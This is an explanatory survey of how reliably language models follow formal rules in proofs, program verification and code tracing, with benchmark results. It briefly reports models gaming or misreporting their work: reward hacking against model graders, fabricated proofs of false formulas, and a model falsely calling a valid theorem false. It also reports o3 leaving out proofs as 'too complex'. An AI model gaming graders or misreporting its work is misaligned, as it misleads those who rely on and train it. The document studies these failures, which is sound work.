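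A transformer can also get more steps without writing tokens if it is looped, meaning that it passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can match any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of steps.

### Learning from worked steps

All these results show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training can find them. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a very simple next-token predictor will learn a good approximation.

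The predictor is linear, meaning it scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of its inputs. A single weighted sum cannot compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two bits a and b is 1, but the predictor can compute it by writing one intermediate token. It first writes a token c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then writes 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Choosing the most likely token turns each weighted sum into a 0 or 1, and a long enough series of such choices can reproduce any circuit.

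Malach assumes that the software always picks the most likely token and that the training text spells out every intermediate value. The second assumption is demanding because producing such text generally requires a program that already computes the function. But intermediate values can make learning much easier. For example, it is very hard for common training methods to learn from inputs and answers alone whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of ones. With about log n intermediate tokens, even a linear predictor can learn this efficiently.

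The guarantee allows a small proportion of wrong answers, and it covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In one of Malach's experiments, a simple network without attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from fully worked examples. It got exactly the right answer on 96.9 per cent of 1,000 problems that were not in its training data, compared with 5.3 per cent for GPT-4 in a 2023 test by other researchers. The network had clearly learned something general, but long multiplication carried out correctly would have got every problem right.

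### Whether training finds the algorithm

People can also put an algorithm into a transformer without training. Brösamle and Eckstein wrote software that compiles a Turing machine into a working transformer by calculating the weights from the machine's rules, and tested it on randomly chosen machines. Training instead starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss. A correct checking algorithm would be one way to get a low loss on text about proofs, but a shortcut that works on most of the training examples may be easier to reach.

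Training sometimes produces recognisable algorithms, such as Claude's method of predicting line breaks by rotating helical structures. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by depth-first search, which means trying a digit, continuing, and going back after a contradiction. The models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size without summaries failed once the text passed a certain length. Making these models larger helped, as the theory had suggested, while storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference. In theory, transformers can also express any finite-state machine up to a given input length, but in practice they are hard to train on such tasks.

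*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a simple task that next-token training can fail to teach. The model receives a shuffled list of arrows that form separate paths from one starting point, and it has to write the path to a given goal. Suppose the arrows are S→a, a→b, b→c, S→d, d→e and e→f, and the goal is f. The answer is S, d, e, f, which is easiest to find by following the arrows backwards from f.

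Teacher forcing reveals most of this answer to the model. When the model has to predict e, its input already includes S and d, so it only needs to find the arrow that starts at d and can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Only the first step, from S to d, requires looking ahead. Once the model has learned the shortcut for the other steps, this single token gives too weak a signal for it to learn the backward search. When it later has to produce a path by itself, it picks a branch roughly at random and follows it correctly, so it often reaches the wrong end.

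*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) repeated the experiment with two paths of five nodes. Accuracy stayed at 50 per cent with next-token training, but models trained to predict several tokens ahead solved the task. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), next-token training failed again. With five paths of length five, training to predict several tokens ahead failed too, and only a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens got everything right. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites earlier work showing that models of this type can express the solution, so the problem is not a lack of capacity.

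The failure also depends on how researchers set up the task. Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* showed that teacher forcing can teach the task in other settings. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise the arrows of one fixed graph during training, instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. The models then found paths they had never seen in full, even in very large graphs. The researchers attribute this to the models storing the nodes as points in a space where distance reflects the number of steps between them, which makes the right branch easy to identify.

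Published proofs often have a similar structure to the path task. A textbook proof in analysis may begin with "let δ = ε/3", a choice that makes sense only after a calculation several lines later. A model trained on finished proofs learns to predict the choice before the reason for it. Rough work and chains of thought can put the reason first. Reinforcement learning with a checker as the reward also avoids teacher forcing, because the model has to continue its own attempts rather than a correct proof someone else started.

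### Whether errors accumulate

Even a well-trained predictor makes occasional mistakes, and a longer proof has more steps where one can occur. If each step is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, a derivation of L steps is error-free with probability (1 − ε)ᴸ. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a 1,000-step derivation is error-free about 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-step derivation about once in 22,000 attempts. Critics of language models, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, have used this argument to question whether token-by-token generation can work for long outputs.

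The Riemann Hypothesis proof has 17,374,215 lines, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, a file of that length would be error-free about 3 times in 100 million. An even chance would require an error rate of about one in 25 million lines. Lean's kernel nevertheless accepted the proof. Either Claude's error rate was extraordinarily low or, much more plausibly, the work involved finding and correcting errors before the final version.

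The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they probably cluster in difficult passages. If errors average one per 1,000 steps but come in bursts of ten, there is only one burst for every ten 1,000-step derivations, and about 90 per cent of derivations contain no error.

Errors can also cluster because one mistake makes others more likely. A model trained by teacher forcing has seen only correct text before each prediction, so it may do worse after a mistake of its own. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this can lead to a cascade of errors. Cascades do not affect the chance of a perfect derivation, which depends only on avoiding the first error, but they make it harder to recover from an error.

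The formula also assumes that every error stays in the final text. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a program could check each step and make the model redo any step that fails. If the check catches every error and each new attempt is independent, a 1,000-step derivation with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,001 attempts at individual steps, and the result is always correct. A check that catches only 99 per cent of errors still raises the chance of a flawless 1,000-step derivation from 37 to 99 per cent. For the 17.4 million lines, at one error per million, it raises the chance from 3 in 100 million to about 84 per cent.

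Models can do some of this checking themselves. Asperti and colleagues note that in the web text used for pretraining, phrases such as "hold on a second" often come before a correction, so models learn to associate them with reconsidering. A later token can then reject an earlier one, which the formula does not allow for. How often models detect their own mistakes has to be measured. The same weights produce both the step and the review, so a flaw that causes an error may also hide it. A proof checker does not share the model's flaws because it does not use those weights.

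Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no such correction can help if training failed to teach the right step, but it could help in their own example. A program that detected the path ending at the wrong node could send the model back to try another branch, and with two branches one retry would be enough. Correction is harder when the model must make many such choices in a row and the program can check only the end result. Ten two-way guesses have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. If the program could check each guess as the model made it, twenty guesses would need at most twenty retries.

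## How reliably language models follow formal rules on their own

A transformer with suitable weights could check proofs without error, but training may not produce those weights. Researchers can only find out by giving models explicit rules and counting their mistakes.

ProofGrid is a collection of such tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025) introduced it with results for 15 models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, expanded it to 15 tasks and 24 models. The newest models tested are GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, so the results don't cover the models of mid-2026.

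### Writing proofs in an unfamiliar language

Most of ProofGrid's problems are in propositional logic and use bare letters, so a model has no subject matter to remember. One easy problem is to derive "B or D" from "if A then B", "if not A then C" and "if C then D". The model has to write its proof in NDL, a small language that the prompt describes in full. Each step names a rule and the formulas it applies to. For example, `B BY mp on premise-1, A` derives B from the first premise and A by modus ponens. The proof considers two cases. If A holds, B follows, and therefore "B or D". If A does not hold, C follows, then D, and therefore "B or D".

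Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored each model's proofs of 400 such problems with two checkers. The strict checker applied the rules of NDL. The lenient checker repaired missing brackets and similar slips, and overlooked some misapplied rules. For instance, it treated A and "not not A" as the same formula, and it let a model use the rule for extracting the left half of "p and q" when it needed the right half. It still rejected any step whose conclusion did not follow from what the model had already established.

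| Model | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

Across all 24 models, the lenient score was 19 percentage points higher on average. In one failed proof, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized the argument correctly in English but misread the formal notation. The prompt explains that in NDL, `p & q & r` means `p & (q & r)`, but Gemini treated it as `(p & q) & r`. It therefore used the rule for extracting the left half as if it gave `p & q`, when it gives only `p`. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models are considerably better at finding a proof strategy than at turning it into a correct formal proof.

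They are undecided about how much the slips matter. Even a brilliant logician would make some mistakes in a new notation, but NDL has few rules, the prompt illustrates them with examples, and the notation resembles programming languages that models know well. The lenient score better measures whether a model has understood an argument, but the strict score is more relevant to whether models follow formal rules, because misreading how `&` groups and choosing the wrong extraction rule both break those rules.

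These failures have become much rarer. On the strict score, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 10 per cent, GPT-5 got 62, GPT-5.1 got 78 and GPT-5.2 got 84.

### Problems where the proof is hard to find

Another 300 problems are harder but use a simpler notation. Its only inference rule lets a model derive a formula from up to five earlier ones if the formula follows from them, and a separate program checks whether it does. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 72 per cent of these problems, GPT-5.2 53 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 44 per cent.

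The leading models solved nearly all the problems that consist of long chains of dependencies. They did much worse on problems that depend on an unstated counting argument. One family of these problems describes a network in which each point has a rule requiring either an odd or an even number of its links to be switched on. Each switched-on link is counted twice, once at each end, so the counts for all the points must add up to an even number. If the rules require an odd total, they cannot all hold. This argument is short for someone who can see the network, but the model receives only a list of formulas about A1, A2 and so on, and no small group of them is contradictory.

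The difficult problems were not larger than the easy ones. Standard automated provers that work by combining pairs of formulas also have difficulty with the difficult problems, although those provers never misapply a rule. A model's failure to solve one is therefore not evidence that it cannot follow rules, and the text it writes when it fails is more informative.

ProofGrid includes tasks in the Hilbert calculus, a formal system with three axiom patterns and modus ponens as its only rule. A very short program could check proofs in this system, but finding them is notoriously hard. On 200 fairly short problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's strict score was 55 per cent, GPT-5.2's was 26 and Claude Opus 4.5's was 14. Of ten leading models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro (in 9 steps) and GPT-5.2 (in 25) proved "if A then not not A". Many of the failed proofs break the rules. Some apply modus ponens to "if p then q"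 and a formula other than p, while others cite an axiom that does not exist.

Models also produce proofs of false statements. In a 2025 paper, Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, to prove formulas from a family in which every other formula is a theorem. Most of the models made up proofs for the formulas that are not theorems.

Some models sometimes decline to give a proof. OpenAI's o3 left out some proofs, writing that the problem was too complex. GPT-5.2 once declined to prove a valid theorem, wrongly calling it false and offering a supposed counterexample.

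### Errors that models recognise when asked

Many of the errors in the 300 harder proofs are elementary. For example, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10", a fallacy that students learn to avoid in introductory logic courses.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou examined proofs written by nine leading models. They took one false step from each proof that contained any, 928 in total, and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. Every model rejected all of its own false steps and on average rated the errors as easy or trivial to spot. For each step, it also gave a correct counterexample, an assignment of true and false that shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. The counterexamples are important because a model that always answered "no" would also have rejected every step, but could not have supplied them.

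Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn this result into an "epistemic stability index". If f is the proportion of a model's proofs that contain a step the model rejects when asked separately, then

```
ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6
```

A model that never contradicts itself scores 1 on the index, but scores cannot be read as probabilities because the index uses a logarithm to magnify small inconsistencies. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.62. Its proofs conflicted with its own judgement in 58 out of 300 cases, or 19 per cent, although its score has been interpreted as a nearly 40 per cent chance of conflict. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.27, the proportion was 54 per cent.

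The same data can help test whether errors occur independently at each step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that about 2.5 per cent of the lines in Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs contain a logical error. If these errors were independent, only about 8 per cent of 100-line proofs would be free of them. Yet 72 per cent of Gemini's proofs were correct, so all of its roughly 1,046 errors were in the other 28 per cent, an average of about a dozen per failed proof. Most errors probably come from attempts that had already gone wrong, rather than from a small, constant risk at every step.

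Since models can recognise these errors, they could presumably remove many of them by checking each step separately.

### Checking and completing proofs

ProofGrid also tests how well models check proofs. One task uses 300 finished proofs of largely the same harder problems, with a median length of about 72 steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou corrupted 53 of them, for example by negating the conclusion of a step. The model has to decide whether each proof is correct and, if it isn't, find the first error.

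Models did much better at this than at writing the proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93 per cent, compared with 44 for writing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96, compared with 72. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because answering "correct" every time would score 82 per cent. The two kinds of mistake are more informative than the overall scores. In the table, the rates for verdicts alone don't take into account whether the model found the right error, and most of the figures in the last column are approximate because they were calculated from other reported scores.

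| Model | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 100% |

DeepSeek V3 accepted no wrong proofs, but only because it rejected every proof, so it is useless as a checker. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is impressive, but the test included only 53 wrong proofs, so its true rate of accepting them could be as high as about 5 per cent. Errors made by negating a formula may also be easier to spot than mistakes in a plausible argument.

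Proof length made little difference to how well the twelve best models did when the proofs had no more than a few hundred short steps. The models had more trouble with 15 much longer proofs, which had up to 825 steps and contained very large formulas.

Other tasks combine reading and writing. In one, the model restores hidden formulas and rule names so that the proof works again. In another, it replaces whole missing passages. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 replaced the missing passages correctly in 85 per cent of 200 proofs, while no other model reached 60 per cent. Those scores are more than a year old.

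### Reconstructing the verification of a program

Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, tested models on filling gaps in proofs about programs. Their benchmark, VCoT-Bench, uses 150 programs written in Rust and verified with a tool called Verus. A programmer gives Verus a specification and hints, such as a loop invariant, which is a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. Verus passes the resulting logical problem to an automatic solver, Z3.

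Z3's proofs are nearly unreadable. Its proof for a short program that replaces the last element of one list with the contents of another runs to 10,003 lines, and more than 80 per cent of them are trivial steps such as showing that something equals itself. Xie and Wang used language models to rewrite these proofs as longer sequences of readable hints, and Verus checked the results. They then created 1,988 tasks by removing parts of the hints and asked ten models to restore the missing parts.

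With about 10 per cent of the blocks of hints missing, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 72 per cent and the weakest, OpenAI's small gpt-oss, scored 33 per cent. With all the blocks missing, Claude scored 17 per cent and a small Qwen 3 model scored less than 1 per cent. Most of the decline happened before 40 per cent of the blocks were missing. Blocks in the middle of a proof were harder to restore than those near the beginning or end. Claude scored 69 per cent at the beginning, 46 per cent in the middle and 66 per cent at the end.

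Xie and Wang infer that models rely on nearby text as scaffolding and do not reason from first principles. But a model that is equally accurate on every block would also show a steep early drop. If it restores each block correctly 70 per cent of the time and every missing block must be right, its success rate is 34 per cent with three missing blocks and 17 per cent with five, and then falls more slowly. The weakness in the middle of proofs is better evidence for their view, since it does not depend on how the score changes as more blocks go missing.

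The scores include partial credit, so they are also not the proportion of programs that the models could verify. A completion with the right meaning but faulty syntax earned half a point, and one with valid syntax but the wrong meaning earned a quarter. GPT-5 mini, another language model, judged the meaning and agreed with Xie and Wang's verdicts 92.7 per cent of the time. The original programs passed with far fewer hints, so Verus often doesn't need many of the restored ones. A model might therefore get a program verified even if it does poorly at reconstructing this particular explanation of why the program is correct.

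Chain of thought did not always help, and Qwen 3 generally did better without it. Gemini 3 Flash also generally beat the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the failed Qwen 3 attempts that Xie and Wang examined, the model often started with a reasonable plan, then slightly changed a condition or relied on a lemma that did not exist.

### Proofs in ordinary language and automatic graders

Most mathematicians write their proofs in prose, and language models were weak at this until recently. Lemmata's *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, a blog post from the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, reports that the best models solved only the two easiest of the six problems in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

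One problem the models failed concerns a polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every degree-k divisor of P has a zero coefficient, and the task is to show that P cannot have only real roots. Most solutions start by reducing the problem to the case n = k + 1. If a P of higher degree had only real roots, keeping just k + 1 of them would give a smaller polynomial with the same properties. The blogger sampled Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini dozens of times, and also asked for as many preliminary observations as possible, but neither model produced this step. When the blogger suggested it to o4-mini, the model correctly explained why it worked.

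In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, and OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's solutions.

Expert graders are too slow and expensive for training, which can involve enormous numbers of attempts. Lemmata describes a substitute in which people judge a collection of proofs as correct or incorrect, and developers train a model to predict their judgements. That model supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers can also train the model to judge individual steps, as OpenAI did in 2023 for simpler problems that involve calculation. Or they can give the grading model a marking scheme, with a point for the reduction to n = k + 1, for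 example, so that it only has to recognise whether a particular idea is present.

The main danger is reward hacking, in which training favours whatever the grader scores highly, including errors it misses. DeepSeek gave this as its reason for not using such graders to train R1. R1's training problems had short answers, which are easier to judge than proofs.

ProofGrid's error rates can be used to estimate how many of the proofs a model grader accepts are wrong, although ProofGrid's proofs are formal and its graders are general-purpose models. Suppose one attempt in ten is correct and a grader, like Claude Opus 4.5, accepts 9 per cent of wrong proofs and 96 per cent of correct ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would accept 96 correct proofs and 81 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Training a model against this grader would probably make the problem worse, because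 the model's new attempts would contain more of the errors the grader misses.

### Imitation and rule-following

Several of these results could support the view that language models merely imitate familiar text. Models add comments in the style of the programming language C to their NDL proofs, and nest one proof inside another where NDL does not allow it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute such errors to habits from pretraining that the instructions do not override. They also note that o4-mini, which reportedly scored 99.5 per cent on a 2025 mathematics contest with numerical answers, usually ranked in the bottom half of the models on ProofGrid.

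Rewording a problem can also affect how well models do. Proving q from the premise p is logically equivalent to proving "if p then q", and turning the first form into the second takes one extra step. Someone who had fully mastered the rules would hardly notice the change, but in the 2025 tests it lowered the scores of even the best models, especially on larger problems.

Simple imitation cannot explain the successes, however. Models had seen virtually no NDL in pretraining, and the problems were randomly generated or heavily disguised formulas. In over a dozen problems that were disguised network-colouring tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out what the letters stood for. In one case, it noticed that certain groups of three letters each represented a point that could have one of three colours. It then found four points that were all linked to each other, which would need four colours, and outlined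 a case-by-case proof of the contradiction. Gemini probably learned about network colouring from text, but it had to find the network in the formulas itself.

The comparison with people is less clear. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a competent mathematician would not derive A15 from "A16 or A15", and that a beginner who did so would make the same mistake if asked about that step on its own. But people also drop minus signs and misread subscripts in long calculations, then see the mistake as soon as someone points it out. Some of the models' errors look like these slips. For example, Gemini misused a premise that was next to one that would have justified its conclusion. Other errors do not, such as deriving a contradiction from A4 and "not A15". A fair test would have people write proofs of similar length in an unfamiliar notation, with no chance to correct them afterwards.

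One model's failure to master even a small set of rules is also weak evidence that next-token predictors in general cannot do so. In mid-2025, o4-mini had a strict score of 30 per cent on the easier proofs, but Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 93 per cent on the same problems. Even the best models in these tests still make mistakes, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the wrong verdict on about 2 per cent of the finished proofs, while a correctly written checking program would have judged them all correctly.

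## Running, tracing and proving a program

A Python interpreter runs code by applying the language's rules to one line after another, much as a proof checker applies rules of inference. Working out what code does without running it is therefore another test of whether a language model can follow fixed rules. The task also shows the difference between knowing what a program does on one input and knowing what it does on all inputs.

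### One loop, traced and proved

This loop adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
```

A trace is the sequence of values that the variables take while the program runs on one input. For n = 3, it is:

| Point in the run | i | s |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 0 |
| After the first pass | 1 | 1 |
| After the second pass | 2 | 3 |
| After the third pass | 3 | 6 |

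The loop then stops, because 3 < 3 is false. The result, 6, agrees with the formula n(n + 1)/2. This trace establishes that the program gives the correct result for n = 3, but does not establish this for any other input. The computer scientist Alastair Donaldson (2026), who has worked on both verification and testing, cites Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none.

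A proof can cover every n of at least 0. It uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Here the invariant is that s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n. The proof has three steps:

- Before the loop, i and s are both 0. The formula gives 0, and 0 ≤ n because n is at least 0.
- Suppose the invariant holds and the loop runs again. Then i < n, so i is still at most n after it goes up by 1. The new sum is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the formula with i + 1 in place of i.
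- When the loop stops, i < n is false, so i ≥ n. The invariant says that i ≤ n. Therefore i = n, and s = n(n + 1)/2.

The loop does stop, because n − i shrinks by 1 on each pass and cannot go below 0.

For n = −2, the loop never runs and s stays at 0, but the formula gives (−2)(−1)/2 = 1. The proof fails at its first step, since 0 ≤ −2 is false. The specification therefore needs the precondition n ≥ 0, a condition that the input must meet. A failed proof attempt is not by itself evidence of a bug, because for n = −1 the same step fails even though the result is right, as the formula also gives 0.

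### Hoare triples and verification conditions

In 1969, Tony Hoare published a formal system for arguments of this kind. Its statements, now called Hoare triples, have the form {P} C {Q}, where C is a piece of program, P is a precondition and Q is a postcondition. The triple means that if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. The proof above establishes

```
{n ≥ 0}  the summing program  {s = n(n+1)/2}
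```

A triple covers only the runs in which C finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies every triple. Proving that the program stops requires a separate argument, like the one about n − i.

Each construct of the programming language has its own rule. The rule for assignment is {Q[e/x]} x = e {Q}, where Q[e/x] means Q with e in place of x. For example, for s = 6 to hold after `s = s + i`, s + i = 6 must hold before it. The rule for loops says that if {I and b} C {I} holds, then so does {I} while b: C {I and not b}. In other words, if one pass through the body preserves I, so does the whole loop, and b is false when the loop ends.

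A tool can apply these rules mechanically, working backwards through the code, until it has formulas that no longer mention the program. They are called verification conditions. The summing program has three, which match the three steps of the proof:

```
1.  n ≥ 0
      implies  0 = 0(0+1)/2  and  0 ≤ n
2.  s = i(i+1)/2  and  i ≤ n  and  i < n
      implies  s + i + 1 = (i+1)(i+2)/2  and  i + 1 ≤ n
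3.  s = i(i+1)/2  and  i ≤ n  and  not (i < n)
      implies  s = n(n+1)/2
```

The tools for verification languages such as Dafny, F* and Verus generate these conditions from the programmer's specification and invariants, then pass them to an SMT solver such as Z3. An SMT solver searches for numbers, lists or other data that make a formula true. To prove a condition, the tool uses the solver to search for values that would make the condition false. If the solver shows that none exist, the condition is proved. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) lists cryptographic libraries, distributed systems and storage software among the programs that researchers have verified with such tools.

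Solvers sometimes fail on conditions that are true. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example in which Dafny needed an extra lemma to prove that (a + n)/n = a/n + 1 when n is not zero. According to Donaldson, renaming variables or reordering assertions can make a proof that used to succeed fail, and engineers at Amazon Web Services have reported that this brittleness delayed deployments. These failures slow the work, but they do not make the tool accept a wrong program. A bug in the solver or in the code that generates the conditions could make it do so. Lean's kernel rechecks the proofs its automation produces, but Dafny's users normally have to trust both components.

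Proof assistants avoid that dependence but require more human effort. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and its main proofs in Isabelle take up about 165,000 lines. Much of the difficulty in either approach is finding invariants and lemmas. Donaldson now finds language models "shockingly good" at finding them.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution lies between a trace and a proof. The tool runs the program on a symbol instead of a number, and at each branch it records the condition under which the program goes that way. For the summing loop it finds these paths:

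| Condition on n | Passes through the loop | Final s |
|---|---|---|
| n ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n = 2 | 2 | 3 |
| n = 3 | 3 | 6 |

The path for n ≤ 0 covers infinitely many inputs. If the specification had no precondition, the tool would use a solver to check whether any n ≤ 0 makes n(n + 1)/2 differ from 0, and the solver could find n = −2 without anyone having to think of trying it.

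With the precondition n ≥ 0, each path covers a single input, so there are infinitely many paths. A tool that stops after 50 passes through the loop has not checked n = 51. Bounded model checkers, such as CBMC for C programs, have the same limitation because they unroll each loop a fixed number of times. A program without loops or recursion has finitely many paths, so symbolic execution can cover all its inputs if the solver can handle the conditions. For instance, a program that returns the absolute value of n has two paths.

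### What undecidability rules out

Turing proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop. Rice's theorem generalizes this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* that the theorem covers the main questions in verification, including whether a program uses memory safely and whether two programs are equivalent.

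So no tool, including a language model, can correctly determine whether a program meets its specification in every case, although people can still prove particular programs correct, such as the summing loop. Verification tools therefore sometimes stop without an answer, require people to supply invariants, or check only runs up to a certain length. Even when given an invariant, a tool may be unable to decide the resulting conditions, because no algorithm can decide all statements about multiplication of whole numbers.

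Tracing, by contrast, always gives the right answer if the run finishes and each step follows the rules. Undecidability therefore cannot explain a model's mistake in tracing such a run.

### How well models predict what code does

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this ability. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. For each function, a model has to predict the output from a given input, or find an input that produces a given output. In early 2024, GPT-4 with a chain of thought got 81 per cent of the outputs and 75 per cent of the inputs right.

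By the end of 2025, leading models scored about 99 per cent on predicting program outputs. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether this accuracy held when the inputs changed, using ten variations of the input for each of 684 CRUXEval programs.

| Model | Original inputs | Changed inputs | Programs with all ten changed inputs right |
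|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 80% | 56% |

GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to about 76 per cent when the researchers kept the original inputs but renamed the variables or rearranged the code without changing what it does. A plausible explanation is that the model had partly memorised CRUXEval, which has been public since January 2024. Spiess and colleagues ran all three models with their default settings. If GPT-5.2's default involves less reasoning than GPT-5 Nano's, that could explain how the much smaller model beat it. GPT-5.2's mistakes were concentrated in certain programs. It got ten answers out of ten right for 56 per cent of the programs, but with an accuracy of 80 per cent and independent errors it would have done so for only about a tenth.

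Inputs that make a program crash were harder for all three models. GPT-5 Nano named the right error 72 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49 per cent and GPT-5.2 15 per cent. The prompt asked for a return value, which may have encouraged the models to make one up.

### Longer runs and larger programs

CRUXEval's functions are short, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can follow long computations. Spiess and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as a run involved more decisions, such as whether to repeat a loop. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) studied this with 400 cases from 371 longer programs in Python and C++, most of them solutions to hard programming-contest problems.

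In each case, the model predicts the program's output for two inputs, one that gives a short run and one that gives a longer run. It also predicts the values of several variables at two points in the longer run, partway through a loop and just after it. In one case, the short run repeats the loop 5 times and the longer run repeats it 1,002 times, and the model must give three values after 501 passes. The models could not run code or use other tools. The table shows the percentage of completed answers that were right.

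| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, longer run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

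The reasoning setting mattered more than the choice of model. This is what the theory of chains of thought would lead one to expect.

Accuracy was lower on longer runs. Among matched Python cases with the four high-reasoning settings, moving to the longer run turned 339 right answers wrong and 26 wrong answers right. Chen and colleagues do not attribute this to length alone, because a new input can also involve larger numbers, different branches and a longer answer.

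Someone who recognises the summing loop can say that n = 100 gives 5,050 without following its passes, and a model may likewise recognise a contest problem and solve it another way. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right output for 77 per cent of the longer runs, but when asked for the variables' values just after the loop, it got them right for only 63.5 per cent. Perhaps it did not trace all the runs whose output it got right. But the questions about variables also use slightly altered code and require several values to be right at once, so the difference may have other causes.

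Another 30 of the 400 cases use a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol and the other models got almost none of these right. The best setting produced 6 correct answers out of 120, and the other six settings produced none.

Language models also have difficulty with whole software projects. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) introduces SWE-FLUX, a set of questions about what happens inside real Python projects when their tests run. A typical question concerns a run with 603 function calls and nearly 4,000 executed lines. On questions about the program's state during a single test, the best of five models scored 48 per cent and the average was 25 per cent.

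A programmer who wants a trace can usually run the program, which takes little effort and gives an exact result. Predictions are useful when running the code is impossible or takes a lot of time or computing power. As evidence of how models reason, the scores show that models with enough room to write can follow many fairly long computations, but far less reliably than an interpreter does.

### Familiar symbols with new meanings

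An interpreter applies a language's rules even when they give familiar symbols unusual meanings. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes two altered versions of a small programming language called C*. The prompt states each version's rules in full. In one version, familiar symbols swap meanings, so that + subtracts and < means "greater than". In the other, unfamiliar symbols replace the usual ones. If Python had the swapped rules, the summing loop would do nothing for n = 3, but for n = −2 it would run twice and finish with s = 3.

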